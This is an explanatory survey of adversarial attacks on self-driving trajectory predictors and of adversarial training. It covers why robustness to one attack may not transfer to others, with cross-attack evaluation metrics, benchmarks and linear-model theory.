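# Why trajectory predictors hardened against one adversarial attack can fail against others

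## Trajectory predictors, the attacks on them and adversarial training

A trajectory predictor is a model that forecasts where a road user will be over the next few seconds from its recent positions. Self-driving cars constantly rely on these forecasts, for example to decide whether to brake because a van in the next lane is about to cut in. Modern predictors are mostly neural networks, and like neural networks in general, they can be made to give badly wrong outputs by small, carefully computed changes to their input, called adversarial attacks. The most common defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked inputs so that it learns to forecast correctly despite them. This works fairly well against the attack used in training, but the benefit may be much smaller against an attack with a different goal or different limits on the alteration, and developers can't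 know which attack a car will face.

### The prediction task

*Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving system as a chain of modules. Perception finds the surrounding vehicles in camera images and laser scans. The predictor uses their observed paths and a map to forecast where they will go. Planning then chooses the car's own path, and control operates the car. A bad forecast can therefore affect braking even when perception has located every vehicle correctly.

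*Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) provides a concrete version of the task. Its dataset, collected with self-driving cars in Pittsburgh and Miami, contains 324,557 five-second sequences, with ten recorded positions (waypoints) per second. Each waypoint is a pair of coordinates seen from above. The predictor receives one vehicle's first 20 waypoints (two seconds) and has to produce the next 30 (three seconds). It may also use the paths of neighbouring cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and a map of lane centrelines and driveable areas. Most cars at any moment are parked or moving at a steady speed, which makes their paths uninteresting to forecast, so the team selected vehicles that were at intersections, turning, changing lanes or in dense traffic.

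### Measuring the error

Two distances in metres serve as the standard scores. Write *p*ᵢ for the predicted position at future step *i*, *s*ᵢ for the true one, and *L* for the number of future steps. The average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are then

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert p_i - s_i\rVert_2, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert p_L - s_L\rVert_2 .$$

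Many predictors give several candidate futures, since a car at a junction may turn or go straight on. Argoverse scores only the candidate whose endpoint is closest to the true one. The miss rate is the share of scenes in which even that candidate ends more than 2 m from the true endpoint. Chang and colleagues found that assuming constant velocity gave an ADE of 3.53 m and an FDE of 7.89 m. A basic recurrent network with a single guess reached 2.15 m and 4.97 m, and missed in three scenes out of four. LaneGCN, the later graph network on which Jiao's team built, has an ADE of roughly 1.4 m.

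ADE and FDE carry no information about direction, and direction matters a good deal to a planner. A forecast that is 2 m too far to the left puts a car in the wrong lane; one that is 2 m too far forward may be harmless. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore project the error onto a chosen direction:

$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(p_i - s_i)^{\top} R(s_{i+1}, s_i),$$

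where *R* gives a vector of length one. For longitudinal error, *R* points along the true path, from one true waypoint to the next. For lateral error it points at a right angle to that. If a predicted waypoint lies 3 m ahead of the true one and 1 m to its left, the forward error is 3 m, the leftward error 1 m and the rightward error −1 m, while the plain distance is about 3.2 m.

Because lateral error is signed, leftward and rightward errors cancel when averaged over many scenes. GRIP++, one of the predictors Zhang's team tested, had an ADE of 1.97 m on ordinary traffic from the Apolloscape dataset, but its average lateral error was only about one centimetre because it erred to both sides equally. Percentage increases from such a small baseline mean very little, so it is better to report changes in lateral error in metres.

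### How an attack works

Zhang's team designed what they describe as the first adversarial attack on predictors for self-driving cars. The attacker drives near the victim along a path that differs slightly from a normal one, causing the victim's predictor to forecast a manoeuvre that does not happen. The attacker does this without tampering with the victim's sensors or software.

Two limits keep the altered path plausible. No waypoint may move by more than 1 m, because a car 1.7 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has 1 m to spare on each side. Speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration must also stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the dataset. Within these limits, the attacker looks for the path that maximizes one of six measures of forecast error: ADE, FDE, or the error to the left, right, front or rear.

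The main search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from some small perturbation δ of the past waypoints, runs the predictor, and computes how the chosen error would change if each coordinate moved a little. Then the attacker shifts the coordinates in the direction that raises the error, pulls the result back inside the limits, and repeats. In its usual form one step reads

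$$\delta^{(m+1)} = \Pi_S\!\left(\delta^{(m)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}\right),$$

where *S* is the set of permitted perturbations, Π returns a point to that set, α is the step size and 𝓛 is the error under attack. Zhang's version takes up to 100 steps and handles the return differently: it shrinks the whole perturbation by a common factor until every limit holds.

PGD requires access to the model's internals. For attackers without it, the team used particle swarm optimisation, in which ten candidate perturbations move through the space of permitted changes, guided by the best results so far. This "black-box" search needs only the predictor's outputs. It did about as well as PGD, probably because it has only twelve numbers to adjust, two for each of the six past waypoints in an Apolloscape input.

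Across ten combinations of predictor and dataset, with 100 scenes from each dataset, the gradient-based attack raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average. Lateral deviation reached 2.03 m and longitudinal deviation 3.84 m. The effect varied widely. On highway traffic, GRIP++'s error rose by about a quarter, from an already poor 7.29 m to 9.24 m, while on Apolloscape, Trajectron++'s error rose from 1.31 m to 7.11 m. Trajectron++ was more accurate than the simpler FQA on clean Apolloscape data but less accurate under attack, so accuracy on clean data is not a reliable guide to robustness. With the cap tightened to 0.2 m, ADE on Apolloscape still rose by 86%. The attack was less effective when it had to deceive the predictor for three seconds, with the rise in error falling from 239% to 142%. In one such case, with a cap of 0.5 m, the false lane change would have made the planner of an open-source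 driving system brake at 12 m/s², an emergency stop.

Researchers disagree about whether a real car could drive these paths. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, ran the same attack on left turns from a driving simulator. The altered paths required average accelerations above 30 m/s², about three times gravity, and turning circles a few centimetres across. Part of the disagreement may come from the sampling rate. Moving a single waypoint by 20 cm implies accelerations of 20 to 40 m/s² when waypoints are 0.1 s apart, as in the simulator data, but only 0.8 to 1.6 m/s² when they are 0.5 s apart, as in Apolloscape. When the team altered acceleration and curvature instead of positions, which keeps the path drivable, ADE rose from 0.115 m to 1.03 m, compared with 3.07 m under Zhang's attack. It rose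 only to 0.25 m when the car's later path also had to stay close to the original. The 150% figure from 2022 is therefore best treated as a historical starting point, and it probably overstates what an attacker could achieve.

Trajectory predictors are still vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *DTP-Attack*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) multiplied prediction errors by between 1.9 and 4.2 using only yes-or-no answers about whether the error had passed a threshold. Their search starts with an altered path that already succeeds as an attack and moves it towards the original for as long as it still succeeds. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, also describe even state-of-the-art predictors as highly vulnerable to mild perturbations.

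### The four parts of an attack

An attack on a trajectory predictor has four parts, and any of them can differ between the attack used in training and the one the predictor faces on the road.

| Part | What it settles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which error the attacker maximises | ADE or FDE; lateral or longitudinal error; closeness to a false path of the attacker's choosing; a phantom collision, or the concealment of a real one |
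| Perturbation set | Which changes the attacker may make | Shifts of past waypoints; changes to acceleration and curvature; either of these with limits on the vehicle's dynamics |
| Budget | How large the changes may be | 0.2 m, 0.5 m or 1 m per waypoint |
| Search method | How the attacker looks for the worst permitted change | PGD with few or many steps; particle swarm; a walk along the boundary of success |

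A larger budget only adds options, so an attacker allowed 1 m can do everything that an attacker allowed 0.5 m can. A different perturbation set may allow paths that the old one ruled out and rule out others that it allowed. A new target changes which of the permitted paths the attacker picks, but not which paths are permitted. The search method affects only how near the attacker comes to the worst case, so a weak search can make a fragile predictor look sound in testing.

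Published attacks often differ in several components. Li and colleagues changed the search method, dropped the explicit limits on dynamics, and replaced the fixed budget with a search for the smallest change that succeeds. If a hardened predictor withstood PGD but failed against their attack, a developer could not tell from that result alone which of the three differences was responsible.

### Adversarial training

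The standard formulation comes from image classification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum. For a predictor *f* with parameters θ, past path *X* and true future *Y*, it reads

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,Y\big)\right].$$

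The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted change that does the most damage to this model, and the developer solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep even this damage small.

In each training step, the training program draws a batch of recorded scenes and runs a few iterations of PGD on each scene against the current predictor. Jiao and colleagues alter only one vehicle's past path and leave its neighbours' paths unchanged. The predictor then forecasts from the altered path, and the program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error between this forecast and the future path the vehicle really drove. This assumes that such a small change to the past leaves the true future unchanged. The program then discards the altered paths and generates new ones in the next step, because the predictor has changed and so have its weaknesses.

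In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested the plain form of this procedure before adding refinements for predictors that make random draws. They capped the change to each coordinate at 0.5 m. For the AgentFormer predictor, the training reduced ADE under attack from 5.09 m to 3.81 m but raised clean error from 1.86 m to 2.52 m. The researchers used two PGD steps in training and twenty in testing, a common way to save computation, since each extra training step requires another pass through the network. Even a test on the same attack may therefore differ from training in one of the four parts.

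If the inner maximum in the formula is small for a given scene, no change in *S* can cause a large loss 𝓛 there. This guarantee covers only one perturbation set, one budget and one measure of loss. The formula doesn't specify a search method, but nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so adversarial training uses PGD to approximate it. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the losses it reached were nearly identical, which suggested that the approximation was good. They conjectured that a model robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that relies on gradients. The conjecture concerns different search methods for the same set and loss, so it gives no assurance against an attacker with a different target.

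Zhang and colleagues worried from the start that a predictor trained against one attack might fail against others. They decided against adversarial training partly because of this "poor generality in terms of attack goals" and partly because of the resources it requires. Instead, they tried random augmentation and smoothing of the paths, which together reduced the error under attack by about a quarter.

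### Two meanings of "robust generalisation"

"Robust generalisation" has two meanings in the research literature, one of which is that robustness carries over from training examples to new examples under the same attack. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, against PGD with a fixed budget. Its error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% midway through training and then rose to 51.4% by the end, although its error on attacked training images kept falling. On the larger ImageNet collection, the test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. They named this robust overfitting, and found that stopping training early worked as well as nearly every other remedy they tried.

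Overfitting during adversarial training remains a problem for classifiers. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists it as a central failure mode of adversarial training, with early stopping and averaging model weights as partial remedies. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, observe that it is worse at larger budgets. They suggest that late in training the model abandons features that several classes share, such as the wheels common to cars and trucks. This explanation doesn't directly apply to trajectory predictors, because forecasts have no classes. There is also little evidence from predictors. Cao and colleagues cite overfitting as a reason to add artificial training paths, but in their tests on a smaller AgentFormer, this lowered ADE under attack only from 3.71 m to 3.69 m.

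The other meaning, the relevant one here, is the step from the attack used in training to another type of attack. Jiao and colleagues use the phrase this way when they train a predictor on ADE attacks and test it on lateral ones. The gap is how much more error this predictor has than one trained directly on lateral attacks. Jiao and colleagues also cite Rice's paper as evidence that adversarial training does poorly on unseen attacks, which blurs the distinction, because the overfitting in that paper appears under the same kind of attack used in training. Early stopping can reduce that overfitting without helping against other attacks. It keeps the version of the model with the lowest error under the attack the developer chose to monitor, and that version may still be weak against an attack with a different target.

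## How the gap between seen and unseen attacks is measured

### The cross-attack matrix

To measure how well a defence against one attack works against others, researchers train several copies of a model, each against a different attack, and test every copy against every attack. The results form a cross-attack matrix, with a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) produced one for image classifiers, with 32 attacks of five types, in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*.

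Write $E_{ij}$ for the error, under attack *j*, of the model trained on attack *i*. On the diagonal, where *i* = *j*, the model faces the attack it trained on. Everywhere else the attack is unseen. The cross-attack gap is

$$G_{ij} = E_{ij} - E_{jj},$$

the extra error compared with a specialist trained on attack *j*. A second measure takes the undefended model, with index 0, as its yardstick. If $C_{ij}$ is model *i*'s clean error in the metric of column *j*, the defence removes this share of the attack's damage:

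$$R_{ij} = 1 - \frac{E_{ij} - C_{ij}}{E_{0j} - C_{0j}}.$$

Jiao and colleagues report that the undefended LaneGCN has an ADE of 1.32 m on clean data and 5.17 m under an ADE attack, so the attack increases the error by 3.85 m. If a hypothetical hardened version's ADE rose by only 1 m under the same attack, from 1.5 m to 2.5 m, hardening would have removed 74% of that increase.

The two measures can disagree. In the invented example below, the undefended model has an error of 2.0 m under a lateral attack and 4.0 m under a longitudinal one, and all clean directional errors are zero.

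| Method | Trained on | Error under lateral attack | Error under longitudinal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | Lateral | 0.8 m | 3.0 m |
| Ordinary adversarial training | Longitudinal | 1.6 m | 1.8 m |
| Method A | Lateral | 0.4 m | 2.6 m |
| Method A | Longitudinal | 1.2 m | 1.4 m |
| Method B | Lateral | 1.8 m | 3.4 m |
| Method B | Longitudinal | 1.8 m | 3.4 m |

With ordinary adversarial training, the laterally trained model has a gap of 3.0 − 1.8 = 1.2 m on the longitudinal attack. Method A reduces every error by 0.4 m, yet the gap is still 1.2 m. Method B has no gap because its two models are equally poor, and it does worse than ordinary adversarial training in all four cells, so a smaller gap is not enough to show that a defence has improved. The share of damage removed ranks the methods more sensibly. Against the longitudinal attack, the laterally trained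 model removes 25% of the damage with ordinary adversarial training, 35% with Method A and 15% with Method B.

The share can mislead too, because it subtracts each model's own clean error. Schumann and colleagues (2026) tested randomised smoothing, which averages the forecasts for many noisy copies of the input. With heavy noise, the ADAPT predictor had an ADE of 5.72 m under attack and 6.58 m without one. By the formula, smoothing removed 148% of the damage. But the unsmoothed predictor's error was only 2.95 m under an attack with the same 1 m limit, so smoothing roughly doubled the error under attack.

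Developers also want to know the worst case over all tested attacks, $\max_j E_{ij}$. In metres, this maximum is less informative than it looks, because a forecast's average lateral or longitudinal error can't exceed its ADE. If all the attacks have the same limits and each search finds its true worst case, the maximum just repeats the ADE column. Each row's lowest share of damage removed is a better summary.

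Averages over attacks can hide a very bad worst case. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended image classifiers against 180 attacks (nine types at 20 strengths each). For each attack, it scored a classifier's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a model trained on that attack. The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was 3.30, from a different classifier.

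### Comparable budgets and the UAR score

When two attacks differ only in their target, as ADE and lateral attacks do, the same 1 m cap works for both. Comparison is harder when the perturbation sets differ, because there is no natural way to equate moving a waypoint by 0.5 m with changing an acceleration by 0.5 m/s². Almost any model will look robust to an unseen attack if the attack's budget is too small, and none will if it is too large. Kang, Sun and colleagues show this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) with a classifier trained on L2 attacks, which limit the root of the summed squared pixel changes. The classifier seems to resist "elastic" attacks, which warp the image, when the warping is slight, but stronger warping shows that the robustness didn't carry over.

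Their answer is a score called Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), which judges how hard an attack is by how well specialists cope with it. For attack *A* at size ε, the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(*A*, ε), is the best accuracy that any model trained on *A* achieves. The size used in training may differ from ε, since this sometimes produces a better specialist. UAR then compares a model *M* with the specialists over six sizes:

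$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

A score of 100 means that *M* matches the specialists overall, and 50 means that it has half their accuracy.

The team chooses the six sizes to make different attacks comparable. The range starts at the largest size that keeps a specialist's accuracy within three points of the 87% that an ordinary model reaches on clean images. It ends where the specialist's accuracy drops below 25%, or where the altered images would confuse people. The team computes ATA at sizes that double from the start of the range to the end, and keeps the six whose ATA values are closest to those of a reference attack, L∞, which limits how much any one pixel value can change.

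For an attack that overlays a texture called Gabor noise, this procedure gives sizes of 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600. Despite the jump from 25 to 400, the specialists' accuracies at these sizes fall from 84.0% to 14.6%, close to the L∞ attack's range of 84.6% to 12.9%. The match is much worse for simulated fog, where specialists still have 64.7% accuracy at the largest size.

Kang and colleagues published the ATA values, so other researchers can compute a UAR score with six attack runs and no adversarial training of their own. But the specialists all share one network design, so a stronger network may score higher even if its robustness transfers no better. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the same paper, replaced UAR with plain accuracy averaged over eight attacks at fixed sizes. This measure is simpler, but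 a low score may now mean either that robustness failed to transfer or that the attacks are hard even for specialists.

### Other controls

A fair comparison needs more than matched budgets. Each attack's search should also run until further steps stop helping, since a weak search often understates both the errors and the gap. For UAR, Kang and colleagues used 200 steps in testing, against 10 in training for most attacks, and found little difference when they repeated the tests with 50. In their transfer study, they doubted that even 100 steps had fully solved the elastic attack's search problem. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) warn in *RobustBench* that faulty evaluations tend to overestimate robustness. Their benchmark uses AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, some with access to the model's internals and some without, and they invite outsiders to submit attacks tailored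 to particular defences.

Single training runs are also unreliable. In *STEP*, a benchmarking framework for trajectory predictors, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) trained four predictors nine times each on different splits of the Argoverse 2 dataset. AutoBot's results varied widely, and whether FJMP beat Wayformer on some metrics depended on the split. The gap is a difference between two trained models' errors, so it includes noise from both. If each error has an independent standard deviation of 0.2 m, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.28 m, so a gap of 0.3 m from single runs could easily be due to chance.

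Evaluations should report errors on clean data alongside errors under attack, because a difference between models under attack may reflect a difference they already had on clean data. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), all the models had an ADE and FDE below 0.08 on clean intersection data, which largely rules out this explanation for their differences under attack.

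Each column should also use one error metric for all its rows, normally the one its attack maximises. A clean lateral error near zero, such as the −0.01 m that Jiao and colleagues list for LaneGCN, is weak evidence of accuracy because leftward and rightward errors cancel. A column of lateral errors should therefore come with each model's clean ADE.

An attack counts as unseen only if the developer did not use it at all, even to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Dai and colleagues define any information used to select the model as known to the defender.

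Most attacks alter a car's past path, and the prediction error is then measured against the future path the car originally drove. Schumann and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the car may no longer be able to drive that path after the alteration. Suppose an attacker wants to hide a left turn, but the altered past leaves the car in a position from which it can't turn left. A forecast that it won't turn is then correct, but the benchmark counts it as a large error. Their remedy is to alter the future path too, while keeping it drivable and close to the original.

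### Effects on the plan, and impossible paths

Even a well-controlled matrix of displacement errors doesn't show how much each error would affect the car. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, proposed weighting each road user's error by its influence on the car's plan:

$$\text{PI-metric} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}} f(a, g)\cdot \mathrm{metric}(\hat{s}_a, s_a).$$

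Here 𝒜 is the set of road users, *ŝ*ₐ and *s*ₐ are the predicted and true paths, and the metric can be ADE, FDE or another error. The weight *f* depends on *g*, which measures how much the cost of the car's plan would change if the predicted positions moved slightly. That cost comes from a simple function fitted to recordings of human driving, so it doesn't rely on any particular planner. The function adds up penalties for things like leaving the lane, steering or accelerating hard, and coming close to other road users.

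In their simulated example, a vehicle approaches the car head-on. One forecast has it veering into the car's path and another has it steering away, and both have the same ADE of 0.075. The sensitivities are 0.90 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 for the true path. The weight is one plus any excess over the true path's sensitivity, so it comes to 1.33 for the first forecast and 1 for the second. (The paper gives the resulting difference in score as 25%, though these numbers imply a third.)

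This weighting gives no extra penalty to a forecast that wrongly shows the oncoming vehicle veering away, although that error could hide a real collision. A defence could therefore score well by preventing false alarms while still missing real threats.

In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tested their own attack on the nuScenes dataset and measured its effect with planning-aware metrics. The attack raised AgentFormer's average displacement error (ADE) by 85%, from 1.83 m to 3.39 m, but raised the planning-aware version of ADE by only 49%. Much of the added error therefore seems to have occurred where it mattered less to the plan.

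They also reported violation rates, the share of attacked paths that a real car could not drive, in this case because they curve too sharply. The search attack designed by Zhang's team had violation rates of 9% to 14%, depending on the predictor. When Cao and colleagues gave it realistic limits, the rate fell to zero, but the attack also lost most of its effect. AgentFormer's ADE rose only to 1.88 m, compared with 2.34 m under the original limits. Their own attack, which alters acceleration and curvature, did more damage than the search attack without any violations. When an attack has a high violation rate, a defence can therefore score well against it by resisting paths that no car could drive.

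### What current benchmarks test

STEP covers 12 datasets and nine trajectory predictors. Of the five earlier frameworks in its developers' comparison, only ATLAS had a robustness test, which just adds random noise. STEP includes two types of attack, one on positions and one on acceleration and steering, and users can include attacked paths in the training data.

The robustness experiment that Schumann and colleagues published with it is much narrower. It uses only the second type of attack, with limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 m, on recordings from German roundabouts, and all the predictors were trained on ordinary data. The columns of the results matrix are the predictors for which the team computed the attacks, so the matrix shows whether an attack designed for one predictor also fools another, not whether training on one attack protects against another.

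Some of the errors, measured as the ADE of the best of six forecasts, are also hard to interpret. With a 1 m limit, an attack on ADAPT raised its error from 1.74 m to 2.32 m, while one on Wayformer raised that predictor's error from 1.36 m to 10.23 m. But Wayformer's error was already 10.18 m with a 0.25 m limit, and 10.21 m when that smaller attack was computed for ADAPT instead. Since neither the limit nor the target predictor made much difference, the cause may be something common to all the altered paths, possibly the smoothing that the attack procedure applies to them. Testing the predictors on smoothed but otherwise unaltered paths would help show whether smoothing is responsible.

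The 2026 smoothing study by Schumann and colleagues tests a defence on two predictors and two datasets, but its attacks all maximise ADE and it doesn't include an adversarially trained model. The leaderboard by Dai and colleagues covers hardened models and many attack types, but only for images. Neither of the two trajectory benchmarks can be used to measure the gap between seen and unseen attacks, so the evidence for predictors must come from individual studies, above all the one in which Jiao and colleagues trained on one attack target and tested on others.

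## Theory: why resistance to one kind of perturbation need not extend to another

### Permitted sets and worst-case bounds

If adversarial training keeps a predictor's worst error over a permitted set of perturbations below some limit, the error also stays below that limit for every subset of those perturbations. For example, if the predictor's ADE stays below 2 m however an attacker shifts waypoints by up to 1 m, it also stays below 2 m when those shifts must respect a car's limits on speed and acceleration. The limit doesn't apply to perturbations outside the permitted set, where the error could be 2.1 m or 50 m.

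Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call an attack foreseen if its set of permitted perturbations lies inside the one assumed in training, and unforeseen if its set strictly contains that one. Many pairs of attacks fit neither description. For example, suppose an attacker can perturb 20 waypoints in one coordinate. An L∞ budget of 0.1 m allows the attacker to move every waypoint by 0.1 m, for a total of 2 m. An L1 budget of 1 m rules that out but allows a single waypoint to move by 1 m, which the L∞ budget rules out, so neither set contains the other.

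Something similar to inclusion also applies to the errors that attacks target. Average lateral and longitudinal errors can't exceed the average displacement error (ADE), so a limit on the worst ADE also limits them. But limiting only lateral error leaves longitudinal error and ADE unbounded, because a forecast can be in the right lane and still be 20 m too far ahead.

Even when hardening a model against one perturbation also limits the effect of another, that limit may be much weaker than it would be for a model hardened specifically against the second. How much weaker depends on which parts of the input a model relies on.

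### Data on which no classifier resists both attacks

The most clear-cut result comes from classification. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no classifier can resist both a sparse attack, which changes one input a lot, and a dense attack, which changes many inputs a little. Their example has two equally common classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and these inputs:

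$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

The input *x*₀ is a strong feature. If *p*₀ is 0.95, it gives the right answer 95% of the time by itself. Each of the other inputs is a weak feature, almost useless alone. With *d* = 10,000 and α = 2, each weak feature has a mean of 0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. But the sum of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 200 or −200, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time.

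The dense attack moves every weak feature by 2η, or 0.04, towards the other class. The weak features then look exactly as they would in that class, while the strong feature is unchanged. The attack's largest single change is tiny, but its changes sum to 400. The sparse attack flips the strong feature between 1 and −1. Its changes sum to 2, far too little to make much difference to a total of 200. A classifier that reads only *x*₀ therefore resists the dense attack and fails against the sparse one, and a classifier that adds up the weak features does the opposite.

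One might hope that a cleverer combination of the features would resist both. The proof rules this out by comparing the inputs that the two attacks produce:

1. The dense attack on an example of class +1 produces a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1.
2. The sparse attack on an example of class −1 flips its strong feature, which also produces a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1.
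3. These attacked inputs have the same distribution but opposite correct answers. If a classifier answers +1 on a share *a* of them, it is right on a share *a* of the first group and 1 − *a* of the second.
4. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the classifier's accuracy under the dense attack and its accuracy under the sparse attack always add up to 100%.

The average error over the two attacks is thus at least 50%, which a classifier could match by always answering +1. This bound holds regardless of the classifier's design, its training or the amount of data, so no defence can achieve a lower average error on this distribution.

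Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for dense noise and small rotations or shifts of an image. They model a rotation or shift as moving the strong feature to one of *N* positions. For *N* = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has an error below 10% under the noise and another does under the rotations or shifts, but any single classifier's error, averaged over the two kinds of perturbation, is at least about 42.5%.

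These results depend on the budgets being just large enough to reverse a whole group of features. Under other settings of the same example, Tramèr and Boneh show that a nonlinear classifier can resist both the sparse and the dense attack, but not an attacker who splits the budget between them. The proof also requires that at least one of the attacks can alter each informative feature. If the data contained a third informative feature that neither attack could alter, a classifier could rely on that. Trajectory predictors often have such a feature in the map, which an attacker who only drives a car can't change.

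Tramèr and Boneh warn that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data. Their experiments on images found a noticeable trade-off, but robustness to one kind of perturbation did not rule out robustness to another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) calls the theorem a fundamental limitation, but also reports an asymmetry that the theorem does not include: training on attacks with a norm limit helped against most "semantic" attacks, such as natural-looking corruptions, while training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to the norm-limited ones. The mechanism does seem to generalise. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the central point about robust training is that a feature must remain predictive after the allowed perturbation, so a different perturbation can require different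 features.

### A linear forecaster

A forecast is a number that can be off by a little or a lot, so one would expect a trade-off of degree instead of a strict impossibility. A small linear example makes it possible to calculate the size. Take one coordinate of a car's position at ten waypoints per second, with 20 observed waypoints at steps 0 to 19. The task is to forecast the position at step 49, three seconds after the last observation. A linear rule multiplies each waypoint by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

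$$\hat{x}_{49} = \sum_{t=0}^{19} w_t\,x_t, \qquad \sum_{t} w_t = 1, \qquad \sum_{t} t\,w_t = 49.$$

The two conditions on the weights make the rule exact for any car at constant speed. The first makes it predict that a parked car stays where it is, and the second makes it predict a position of 49 m for a car that starts at zero and moves one metre per step. Because there are 20 weights and only two conditions, infinitely many rules satisfy both.

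If the attacker changes waypoint *t* by δₜ, the forecast moves by the sum of *w*ₜδₜ. The best attack depends on how the budget ε limits the changes:

- Under an L∞ limit, the attacker moves every waypoint by ε, forwards where the weight is positive and backwards where it is negative. The damage is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is their L1 norm.
- Under an L2 limit, the attacker moves each waypoint in proportion to its weight, and the damage is ε times the weights' L2 norm.
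- Under an L1 limit, the attacker spends the whole budget on the waypoint with the largest absolute weight, and the damage is ε times that weight.

In each case the damage is the budget times the "dual norm" of the weights, written ‖*w*‖∗. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give the general formula for linear regression. The worst error on one example with input *x* and true value *y* is

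$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\big|\,y-(x+\delta)^{\top}w\,\big| = \big|\,y-x^{\top}w\,\big| + \varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_{*}.$$

For a car at constant speed, the first term is zero, so how well an exact rule withstands an attack depends only on the dual norm. Four exact rules show how much this norm can vary.

An obvious but fragile forecasting rule takes the speed from the last two waypoints and extends it for 30 steps. It gives the last waypoint a weight of 31 and the one before it a weight of −30, so shifting the two by 1 m in opposite directions moves the forecast by 61 m.

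A second rule uses only the first and last waypoints. The average speed between them is (*x*₁₉ − *x*₀)/19 per step, so the forecast is *x*₁₉ + 30(*x*₁₉ − *x*₀)/19. The weights are 49/19 (about 2.58) on the last waypoint and −30/19 (about −1.58) on the first. Their absolute values sum to 4.16, and the root of their summed squares is 3.02.

A third rule fits a straight line to all 20 waypoints by least squares and extends it. The average step is 9.5, step 49 lies 39.5 steps beyond that, and the squared distances of the 20 steps from their average add up to 665. The weights are therefore

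$$w_t = \frac{1}{20} + \frac{39.5\,(t-9.5)}{665}.$$

The weights rise evenly from −0.51 on the first waypoint to 0.61 on the last. The nine negative weights add up to −2.49 and the eleven positive ones to 3.49, so the L1 norm is 5.98. The L2 norm is √(1/20 + 39.5²/665), or 1.55.

The last rule minimizes the largest absolute weight. It assigns −0.402 to each of the first eight waypoints, −0.206 to the ninth and 0.402 to each of the remaining eleven.

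| Rule | Damage per metre of L∞ budget | Damage per metre of L2 budget | Damage per metre of L1 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two waypoints | 61 m | 43.1 m | 31 m |
| First and last waypoints | **4.16 m** | 3.02 m | 2.58 m |
| Least squares | 5.98 m | **1.55 m** | 0.61 m |
| Smallest possible largest weight | 7.84 m | 1.76 m | **0.40 m** |

The bold figures are the lowest that any exact rule can reach. For the L∞ attack, suppose the attacker shifts the first waypoint back by ε, the last one forward by ε, and those between by amounts on a straight line from −ε to +ε. This perturbation is itself a constant-speed movement, so every exact rule must extend it, which shifts the prediction at step 49 by ε(−1 + 2 × 49/19), or 4.16ε. The rule based on the first and last waypoints keeps the worst-case shift to this minimum. For the L2 attack, the least-squares weights lie on a straight line, so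 the attacker's best perturbation is again a constant-speed movement that every exact rule must extend. The same argument works for the L1 attack, with a line that crosses zero at the ninth waypoint.

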